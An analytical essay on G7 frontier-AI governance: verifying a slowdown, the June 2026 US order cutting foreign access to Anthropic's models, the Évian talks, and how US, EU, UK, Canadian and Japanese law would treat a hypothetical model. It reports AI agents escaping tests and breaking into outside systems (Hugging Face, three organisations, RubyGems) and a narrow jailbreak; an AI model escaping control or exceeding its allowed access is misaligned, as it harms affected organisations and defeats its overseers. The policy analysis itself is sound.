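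Reinforcement learning can be hard to distinguish from serving customers, because much of its compute goes into generating a model's attempts at a task, and the chips do similar work in both cases. A developer can also do it in instalments, on a model that finished its main training long ago. An agreement would have to say whether the instalments count towards one total, and inspectors would need the developer's records to add them up.

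Secret data centres are the most obvious way to cheat, but perhaps not the easiest. A large one needs unaccounted-for chips, a lot of electricity and hundreds of people who keep quiet. Scher and colleagues would look for such sites using intelligence agencies, public information and short-notice inspections. None of these methods is certain to work, and smuggled chips or a new domestic manufacturer would make the chip records they depend on less reliable. Secret sites are less of a concern within the G7, since it is difficult to imagine Italy or Canada hiding a frontier data centre from its allies.

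### Checking how a company uses its own models

During a 60-to-90-day wait, the developer may use its new model for safety work and sell it to customers, but may not use it to make future models more capable. Counting chips does almost nothing to verify this, because the permitted and prohibited uses run on the same hardware. Inspectors would have to know what each team asked the model to do, and some cases would be hard to classify, such as a tool that finds errors in training code, which makes the next model both safer and more capable.

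For this reason, Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace. These outsiders have access much like an employee's, check whether the company follows its own safety rules, and report incidents. Anthropic has begun working with them, and Amodei writes that the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* advocates similar steps for the rest of the industry. The method is in use only where a company has agreed to it.

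Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank. That seems right, since an evaluator who finds on day 20 that a company has broken a 90-day wait can tell the public but can't make the company stop. Leicht also worries that evaluators may not be able to tell whether the work is safe, because even people inside the company may not be able to if AI systems build their successors quickly enough.

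### American law and what allies could add

Most frontier training takes place in the United States or is controlled by American companies, so a G7 slowdown would depend largely on American law. A summit text can neither make OpenAI admit an inspector nor punish a company that resumes training early.

The companies cannot easily make a binding deal among themselves either. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products generally risk breaching competition law, whatever the reasons for them.

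Two bills in Congress, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes them, would provide some of what a slowdown requires. The AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier companies to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, and the department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious. Neither bill would itself impose a slowdown, but a government needs incident reports to know when to order a halt and companies that are able to carry it out.

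Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh notes, which may help such bills, though President Trump could still veto them. Leicht believes both Congress and the administration could be willing to restrain AI progress quite soon, with or without a deal with China. If he is right, the other G7 members have little time to influence the design.

Japan and the Netherlands could help most with chips, because their companies supply essential materials and machinery for making them. Inspectors could check the chip count against both countries' shipment records as well as American data. The two governments could also block sales to buyers who won't declare their sites. Amodei's proposals on chips aim mainly at China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei backs: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

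Allied inspectors would make an American slowdown more believable abroad. Washington would hesitate to let foreigners near its companies' most valuable models, but inspectors can count chips and read power meters without seeing a model's parameters. The United States could begin by admitting allied staff for only those two tasks, in return for the same access to data centres in Canada, Europe and Japan. Embedded evaluators see far more, so their findings would probably have to reach the allies through the American government.

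Matching rules across the G7 would keep companies from avoiding a limit by training in another member country. If the United States capped training and Canada did not, an American company might rent a Canadian data centre for its largest runs, unless the American law also applied abroad. Matching rules would also bind Cohere and Mistral AI, which matters little while they trail the leading developers but would matter more if the leaders stopped advancing. The rules would not apply to developers in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months of a purely American pause.

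Without an American law, the other six G7 countries could still delay a model's release in their own markets. This would give their hospitals and banks some time to repair their software, but the developer would keep using the model to build the next one.

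## Unequal capability and access to American models

The allies' main power over American models is to delay their release in the allies' own countries. The US government can act much faster to cut off foreign access. On 12 June 2026 it barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone the same day. Three days later the G7 leaders met at Évian, where the other six governments discussed AI with the US government that had just barred their citizens.

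### Who builds the models

Every G7 country had an AI company at the leaders' lunch in Évian on 17 June, but most of these companies make nothing like Fable 5. Chan's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) and WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) name these guests:

| Country | Developers at the lunch | Best known for |
|---|---|---|
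| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | General-purpose frontier models |
| Canada | Cohere | Language models for businesses |
| France | Mistral AI | General-purpose models, many of them open-weight |
| Germany | Black Forest Labs | Image generation |
| Italy | Domyn | Language models for regulated industries |
| Japan | Sakana AI | Research on new ways to build and combine models |
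| United Kingdom | Synthesia | Video presenters |

Even if Synthesia or Black Forest Labs grew tenfold, neither would offer a British or German bank a substitute for Mythos 5. Cohere and Mistral AI are closer rivals, but Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said at the lunch that democracies should aim to produce not only the best AI but "also the second most capable AI". He sells AI to governments that worry about dependence, so he has no reason to understate what his company can do, yet even he describes second place, which China now holds, as a goal.

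Some of the world's best AI researchers work in Britain for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind's American parent company decides what to release.

Compute raises a similar problem of ownership. A data centre outside Paris gives France jobs, tax revenue and legal authority over the building. But if an American company owns it and runs American models there, an order like the one in June could still stop French customers from using those models, because the June order applied to foreigners wherever they were. Chan quotes Gomez proposing a standard that guarantees "ownership of models, data, and local compute". Even that standard would not cover ownership of chip designs, most of which belong to American companies.

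The allies control things that the United States needs, such as Japanese and Dutch supplies for chipmaking, access to rich markets, and British expertise in testing AI models. But withholding these would take effect slowly, whereas the US government can cut off access to a model within hours. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, the chips already in American data centres would keep running, while Dutch companies would lose sales immediately.

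### The June order

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US order arrives at 5:21 pm Washington time; Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 13 June | A US official confirms that the Commerce Department sent the letter |
| 15 June | The Évian summit opens; delegates raise access with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick |
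| 17 June | AI executives join the leaders for lunch, and the summit ends |
| 1 July | Both models return |

B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) gives the launch date. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports the official's confirmation and calls the order unprecedented. An October article in the legal publication Lawfare gives the date the models returned.

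The order was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying a technology to foreigners. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans lost access too because Anthropic saw no other way to be sure of complying. A company that has never checked its customers' nationality would struggle to start at short notice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they now need ways to do so.

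The US government's letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. In the version it heard about, a user asks the model to read a specific program's code and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor, known flaws. It found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

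The dispute was partly about what kind of jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of help the model is supposed to refuse, while a narrow one unlocks some of it in particular circumstances. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The company also says every model on the market has narrow ones, so withdrawing models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

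That argument is convincing if a narrow jailbreak was all the government had. But the account comes from Anthropic, the company under the order, and the government did not give the company its full reasons, so officials may have known more than they told it. They also had reason to worry about Mythos 5, since Anthropic designed Mythos to find flaws in computer code, and cybersecurity experts thought it might greatly strengthen attacks on banks. A government cannot always wait for proof before acting to prevent such an attack.

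The order's distinction by nationality is harder to explain. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If officials were worried about spies, they could have exempted Canada and Britain, with which the United States already shares intelligence. Officials most likely used export law because it was the quickest option and no American statute let them withdraw a dangerous model from everyone. Anthropic wants the government to have that power, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

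The order also affected people working on safety. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that, before the order, Anthropic had let selected organisations in "more than 15 countries", including health, power and water bodies, use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Read literally, the order also shut out the British officials who had helped test Fable 5 a few weeks earlier.

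### How the allies reacted

Mark Carney, on his way to the summit, told reporters in Ireland that the order showed the need to "build out and diversify". In a speech in Dublin, he said sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said a country that loses access to advanced models "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position".

Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised how dangerous frontier models could be, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He also warned that American AI companies might lose value if access to their products could be switched off suddenly. This is a reasonable point about any supplier, because a hospital that has lost a tool once will pay less for it next time, or will also pay for a substitute.

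The French worried about defence as well as dignity. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* explains that Paris feared both that attackers would use these models and that allies would not have them, when governments need stronger tools to protect energy, water and health networks. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took a softer line. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes her as saying that Europe and America "use each other's trusted technology" and have interconnected financial systems, so safe access to the best models is in both sides' interest. Her argument has some force, because an attack on a European bank that could not find its own security flaws might well spread to banks in New York.

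### What the leaders agreed at Évian

The G7 Research Group notes that the founders and chief executives of several AI companies joined a working session of G7 leaders for the first time. It thinks that the digital commitments made at Évian were few but had enough substance to make up for it. That seems generous for frontier AI. *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026) lists nine texts that the leaders adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, and none was specifically about AI.

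The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier models, which assigns further discussion to finance ministers, central banks and cyber experts. That paragraph does not cover who may use the models. A passage about energy calls on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". Another, mainly about unfair trade practices, commits the G7 to work on reducing "excessive dependencies" in critical technologies and on the risk of "technology leakage". An ally that objects to the June order could quote the energy passage, while Washington could use the trade passage to defend the order.

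Macron told reporters about a further agreement that is not in the statement, under which a number of democracies would build a platform over the coming months to set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security. He said ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. He also said Washington shared the aim of keeping the strongest models away from authoritarian governments and attackers, and argued that democracies could not achieve this by refusing to cooperate with one another.

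### The "trusted partners" idea

The talks about access took place mostly outside the formal sessions. Representatives of several countries raised the matter with Lutnick around the opening dinner on 15 June, according to diplomats who spoke anonymously to Reuters. They discussed letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the restrictions. Al Majalla describes the idea as a compromise between Washington, which would not open its models to everybody, and the Europeans, who would not accept being shut out.

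One of the diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies. If France were the partner, a small French hospital would presumably have the same right to a model as a large bank, and so would France's safety institute. If the partners were companies, Washington could admit the bank and leave out the hospital, and it could later drop a single company without a quarrel between governments. A partnership with companies would be easier for the United States to accept, but one with countries is closer to what von der Leyen asked for when she spoke of "our citizens and companies".

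The White House promised neither. An official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still dealing with its security concerns about the model. On the summit's last day, iTnews described the scheme as still under discussion.

The question of access does not seem to have gone much further in public. Karadeglija reported that Canada's September proposal to its G7 counterparts concerned testing models before release. According to 春夏冬, the digital ministers' October statement stresses the G7's "unique role" in coordination among like-minded countries, but deals with risks and incidents, not access. The November Paris Call, in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, opens with a shared interest in AI that is "widely available to all", but the United States did not sign it.

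Washington may have made private arrangements with some allies, but without such arrangements, their access since 1 July has depended on American decisions that the US government could reverse. The models' return probably made the talks less urgent, which is a pity because governments can agree on rules for a cut-off more easily when none is under way.

### A coalition or a forum

At the lunch, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led coalition to set international rules for AI. The meeting was private, and most public details come from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Amodei wanted members to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models and on trade in chips and important components. Structured access generally means that the developer keeps the model on its own systems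 and decides who may use it and for what. The coalition would exclude China, and its members would also work together against cyber attacks and bioterrorism.

PYMNTS compares the plan to "a kind of NATO for AI" and says that national security has displaced safety as the plan's main concern. This view has some merit, because a coalition meant to keep a technology from an adversary will spend its effort on theft, smuggling and hostile hackers. It might do little to address an American prototype that escapes its American developer's control, as one did the following month.

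Sam Altman called for an "international forum" that sounded more open. It would set "globally accepted standards for testing", give impartial analysis of what models can do and let countries cooperate. Such a forum could publish a standard that Italy or Kenya might use without belonging to a trading bloc. Altman soon made the contrast less clear with a later version that used access to models to enforce compliance.

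Carney reportedly accepted that the United States could take a leading role in setting standards, but he would not comment publicly, and the lunch produced no binding commitments. The headline of Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) ends "and Canada said yes", which suggests a firmer commitment than that. Gomez summed up the mood as "we need something", a very weak consensus.

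### Why the bargain is hard to trust

The United States and its allies could both gain a lot from an exchange. The allies would get reliable access to the best models and some say in the rules. The United States would get safeguards that apply across the richest markets, so that a hacker could not get around them by opening an account in a country with weaker checks. Its companies would also keep their customers.

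The American side of the exchange is only a promise about future behaviour, and an administration that can stop access by letter could break it. The developer cannot offer a better guarantee, because it has to obey. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours even though it thought the order was a mistake. Allies would have to change their laws, and perhaps turn away other suppliers, before they found out whether Washington would keep its word.

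Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ally's hospitals and banks gain 10 a year from the best American model but lose 20 in any year when it suddenly becomes unavailable. A weaker domestic model would be worth 6 a year and would always be available. The ally could also use the American model and pay 1 a year to keep a backup ready, which would reduce the loss from a cut-off to 5. If q is the yearly chance of a cut-off, the American model alone is worth 10 − 20q a year, the domestic model 6, and the American model with a backup 9 − 5q.

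| Yearly chance of a cut-off | American model only | Domestic model only | American model with a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6 | 6 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 8.0 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 70% | −4.0 | 6 | 5.5 |

Without a backup, the ally would give up the American model once q passed 20%. With one, it would stay until q reached 60%. A backup therefore makes an ally more willing to depend on American models, even though Washington might take it as a sign of distrust. Nobody knows the real value of q, but it must have looked higher on 13 June than on 11 June.

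The United States could not sensibly promise never to withdraw a model, because any serious safety regime needs that power, and European regulators would want it too. It could promise a procedure for withdrawals, under which it might give allied governments its reasons in confidence, keep access open for their safety institutes and for organisations repairing critical systems, and give notice unless an attack was imminent. It could also agree that if it judges a model too dangerous for Canadians to use, Americans will lose access too. This last rule would do the most for trust, because every cut-off would also affect American companies and voters, who would complain about a careless one. But the rule would be useless against spying, where nationality can matter, so Washington would probably insist on an exception.

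Congress could make such a promise harder to break by writing it into law, which a president could not reverse by letter. The allies could also set conditions of their own. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, could make their cooperation on chip controls depend on continued access, so that Washington would lose that cooperation if it cut them off. But such threats damage relations with Washington, and they would take effect far too late to counter a cut-off of a few weeks.

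### Closer to Washington or more independent

The allies can respond to their dependence in two broad ways. They can align more closely with the United States, by matching its export controls and joining a coalition it leads, in the hope of becoming too useful to cut off. Or they can build their own capacity. In early June, the European Commission published a "tech sovereignty" package with plans to boost European AI. Chan reports that the Canadian government said the same month that it would help other middle powers, or countries with similar aims, to build a rival to the largest AI companies.

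Both plans came before the order of 12 June, but the order gave their supporters a much better argument. Governments have not really chosen between the two responses. Carney reportedly accepted American leadership on standards in the same week that he called for diversification. Macron pleaded for access and promised more money for French AI in case he didn't get it.

France has already told its civil servants to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video service. That shows some determination, but a frontier model is harder to replace. People can still meet over a slightly worse video service, while a slightly worse security model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds. The allies have a better chance of replacing American models if they pool their money and customers. Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, earlier in 2026 is a small start.

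Whether independent capacity would help joint safety rules depends largely on what the funding pays for. An ally with a usable alternative can refuse an American model that fails a test, as Europe did when it grounded the 737 MAX. Engineers who have trained large models are also better able to examine someone else's. Independent developers do not seem less willing than American companies to accept common commitments. Cohere and Mistral AI signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta did not.

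However, in the race models, extra competitors usually raise the risk of disaster, at least when they are close enough to the leaders to matter. A government that has spent billions on a national champion may also be reluctant to fail the champion's model in a safety test. Open-weight models from such champions would solve the problem of June 2026 for Europe and Canada, and they appeal to customers because no foreign government can switch them off. But European and Canadian governments would also be unable to recall a dangerous model once it was released.

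These dangers are fairly small while the alternatives stay well behind the frontier, and for many purposes they don't need to be closer. A hospital that loses its American model for 19 days needs an adequate replacement to keep its systems running, and last year's level of capability might be enough. Gomez's goal of second place would cost much more and add another developer to the race. Money would do more for joint safety if it went to modest backups for essential services and to compute and staff for the safety institutes. Canada could begin with its own institute, which has no record of running a model in the network's joint tests.

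## Different laws and political aims

Better-staffed safety institutes could warn all seven governments that a model is dangerous, but each government could respond only as its own law allows. Applying those laws, as they stood in December 2026, to one hypothetical model shows how much they differ.

Suppose an American company with yearly sales of $50 billion trains a model in California for 90 days on 100,000 chips, using about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company uses the model internally for two months, then sells access to it throughout the G7. Some weeks later, agents running on the model break out of a test and shut down the computers of a medical supplier in Munich.

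| Where | Before training | Before release | After a serious incident | Who can block the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Nothing compulsory | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | No general duty to report | Commerce Department, through export controls |
| California | Publish a safety framework | Publish a transparency report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nobody, though the attorney general can sue |
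| EU, including France, Germany and Italy | Notify the Commission and begin assessing risks | Test the model, reduce its risks and document it | Report "without undue delay" | European Commission, within the EU |
| United Kingdom | Nothing compulsory | Voluntary tests by the AI Security Institute | No duty specific to AI | Nobody under AI law |
| Canada | Nothing compulsory | Voluntary code of conduct | No duty specific to AI | Nobody under AI law |
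| Japan | Nothing compulsory | Cooperate with the government, without penalties | Cooperate if the government investigates | Nobody under AI law |

The table covers only rules written for AI, plus the export controls that the US government used in June. Laws on hacking, privacy and product safety also apply. No G7 member requires a company to get permission before training a model, and none formally requires a licence to release one.

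### The EU and its three G7 members

The EU has the most demanding rules. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk, or risk of large-scale harm, unless the company can show otherwise. The hypothetical model passes that threshold on the third day of training. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass it. Because runs of this size are planned in advance, this duty could arise before training begins. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers just as risky.

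Before release, the company must test the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model from theft and publish a summary of the training data. It does not have to wait for approval.

The company must also report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that this duty depends entirely on how the Act defines them. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the Munich supplier is running again in two days and no patient is harmed, the company could argue it has nothing to report.

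The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, restrict or withdraw it in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, and for the company in the example the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that a company can say it has shut the model down and moved to another.

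France, Germany and Italy cannot waive these rules, and the Act lets only the Commission enforce them against developers of general-purpose models. The three countries do vote when the EU writes or amends the law. In November 2023 they argued that these developers should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany were considering the interests of their own developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha.

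The French and German positions have since diverged. France hosts international agreements and is also home to a developer that wants to catch up. Germany has more to protect among companies that use AI, such as carmakers and engineering firms, and its government has shifted its focus towards security. The decision to create the German safety institute seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, according to LawAI, although a junior minister has since suggested a broader role. One federal agency is to handle the security of models and another their safety.

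Italy passed a national AI law in September 2025, covering subjects such as medicine, employment and harmful deepfakes. It adds no duties on the training of frontier models. But Italy's privacy regulator can stop a chatbot. In spring 2023 it forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks, until OpenAI gave users more information and control over their data. Other European privacy regulators have similar powers, but they can use them only when privacy law has been breached, and a model's ability to hack hospital computer systems would not in itself be a breach.

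### Washington's order and the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order, the federal government's main text on frontier models, on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing an earlier version. He had worried that the earlier version could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before release, Tech Policy Press reports, and the final order cut this to 30.

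Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with other "trusted partners". The partners can use their early access to repair important systems before the public gets the model. Because the tests measure only hacking, a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen would fall outside the scheme.

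The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law, public standards or a right of appeal. The think tank is left-leaning and opposes Trump on most subjects, but it accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. OpenAI agreed to the limit, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government, so its agreement was voluntary at most in a loose sense.

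California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU figure, so the hypothetical run reaches their threshold after about a month. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, including models they never release.

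New York and Illinois require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Penalties are small for companies this large, at up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York and Illinois.

The states, too, define an incident narrowly. They count harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Munich break-in causes far less damage than that. Unless the agents also hid what they were doing, the company might not have to report it in California, just as it might not have to in Brussels.

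Even these laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A draft being negotiated in the Senate would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The Senate version would be much more useful to the other G7 members because they could talk to an American authority with clear legal powers.

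### Britain, Canada and Japan

Britain's AI Security Institute might test the hypothetical model before release, but it could not stop the developer from releasing it. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to impose binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated "high-impact" systems, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. A voluntary code from 2023 remains in place, and its signatories promise to assess risks and test their systems before release.

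Japan's 2025 AI act directs businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it contains almost no compulsion and sets no fines. Japanese companies often follow official guidance without a penalty, so the law may work better in Japan than its text suggests. It is less certain that a company in San Francisco would respond the same way.

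### The research exemption

The Munich incident involves a model already on sale, so the AI Act clearly covers it. If the agents had escaped a few weeks earlier, during the two months of internal use, the company could have argued that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

The Commission now faces this problem in real cases. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and formally requested more. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies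 as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would say only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the legal dispute in October, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) repeats the main arguments. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a product put into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

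Scannell's reading of the Act's wording seems stronger. The Act is a product law, and nobody had put the July prototype on the market. The exemption does exclude tests under real-world conditions, but an accidental escape hardly counts as a test that the company chose to run under those conditions. The Commission told Soares that duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. That makes sense for a model that later goes on sale, but it does not settle whether the duties apply to one that never does.

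The Commission may have an easier route. OpenAI and Anthropic sell other models in Europe and have signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident. Investigators could ask whether the escapes exposed weak risk management that also affects those products. The Commission seems to read the reporting duty broadly. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software.

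If the courts upheld the Commission's interpretation of the exemption, Europe would gain some authority over prototypes in California, but only after one had done damage in Europe. Many American officials would see this as confirming their fears about foreign regulation. But a European company whose systems had just gone down would find it odd if the law protected it only from models it could buy.

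### The American objection

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI, not its safety. He argued that heavy regulation could kill a young industry and that safety rules often help established companies keep out new ones. He also warned other governments against tightening their rules on American technology firms. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration.

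Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, went further at the United Nations that September, saying that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. He repeated the point at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

The administration's case rests on the United States' lead in AI. In the June order, Trump credits this lead to American talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists staying ahead among the order's aims, alongside stronger cybersecurity. On this view, the two aims are linked because a country with the best models can find the flaws in its own systems before an enemy does. Much of the order therefore concerns defence. It creates a clearing house to find and fix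 software flaws, and tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get good security tools.

Another objection to joint regulation is that American voters can remove their own government if it regulates badly, but have no say over officials in Brussels or at the UN. An international body with real power over frontier AI would mostly have power over American companies.

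These are serious arguments, but they are stronger against some rules than others. A company could lose its lead if it had to wait a year for a licence, but not by spending an afternoon on a form to report an escaped agent. Light regulation is also only one possible reason for the American lead, along with capital, chips, universities and a large home market. The administration has become more cautious as models have grown stronger. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe", as quoted in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules.

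The US government no longer objects to examining AI models itself, or even delaying their release, but it objects to foreign authorities doing so and to laws that would limit its own discretion.

### What the other members want

The European Union wrote the AI Act partly to protect people's health, safety and rights, and partly to give companies one set of rules for 27 countries. The second aim is very close to that of the White House, which wants Congress to replace a patchwork of state laws with a single national rule. European leaders also want more AI companies of their own, and at the Paris summit Macron promised simpler rules as well as investment. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading developers together to discuss the pace of AI, although a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had what it needed to enforce safeguards.

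Britain also declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, but for a different reason from Washington's. Its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Britain wants investment from American AI companies and a say in how governments test those companies' models. A strict British law might put both at risk, since the companies cooperate with Britain's institute voluntarily.

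Canadian policy has changed quickly. When Evan Solomon became AI minister in 2025, he wanted to put more weight on economic benefits and less on warnings and regulation. By September 2026 he was promoting an international body to test models before release. He may have concluded that Canada can't do much about frontier models alone. A country of about 40 million people has good reason to want secure access to foreign AI and some influence over its safety.

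Japan's government wants the country to be the most AI-friendly in the world. Japan has an ageing population and a shortage of workers, and its businesses have been slow to adopt AI, so the government sees a danger in using the technology too little. It prefers international guidelines that countries with different legal systems can accept, like the Hiroshima code it sponsored. This leaves Japan well placed to mediate between the EU and the United States, but with little power to make either change its position.

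### Trade threats and the pressure to loosen the EU Act

The United States has repeatedly used trade pressure to oppose foreign digital taxes and rules. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its planned tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August the EU and the United States promised in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Soon afterwards Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American companies. In December the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service firms in retaliation, and named Mistral AI among the possible targets.

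Most of these disputes were about taxes, competition and social media. But OpenAI and Anthropic are the kind of companies Washington has been defending, and Trump might not care much which European law a fine on them came from. The Commission has to weigh this before it acts. If it imposed the maximum penalty of $1.5 billion on the company in the example, and the United States responded with tariffs on European cars, the German economy could lose more than the fine brought in.

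Pressure on the AI Act has come from inside Europe too. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in its main obligations. France and Germany backed a one-year delay for the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying those rules by up to 16 months. It correctly said that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, but the delay also suited the Act's opponents.

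The proposal left the main duties for frontier models in place, and the Commission's powers over those models took effect on schedule. Europe has so far conceded more on everyday uses of AI than on the most powerful models.

### What common test evidence could settle

The laws have more in common than the politics suggests. CSIS compared six American state bills, the EU code of practice, the commitments that companies made in Seoul and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all of them, developers are to assess a model's risks, reduce them, write a safety framework and publish at least part of it. Laws can also converge quickly. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, New York's law at first differed markedly from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two largely into line.

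Governments with different laws can use the same evidence. Suppose testers find that the hypothetical model takes over a well-defended company network in seven out of ten attempts. The National Security Agency could use that result to decide whether the American scheme covers the model, and the European Commission could use it to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. California could compare it with what the company has published, and Japan could use it to advise hospitals. None of them would have to change its laws or accept another government's decision, so sharing test results would require less of them than mutual recognition.

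Even the different compute thresholds matter little here. A company can calculate the compute for its training run once and give the same figure to regulators in Brussels and Sacramento, who then apply their own thresholds.

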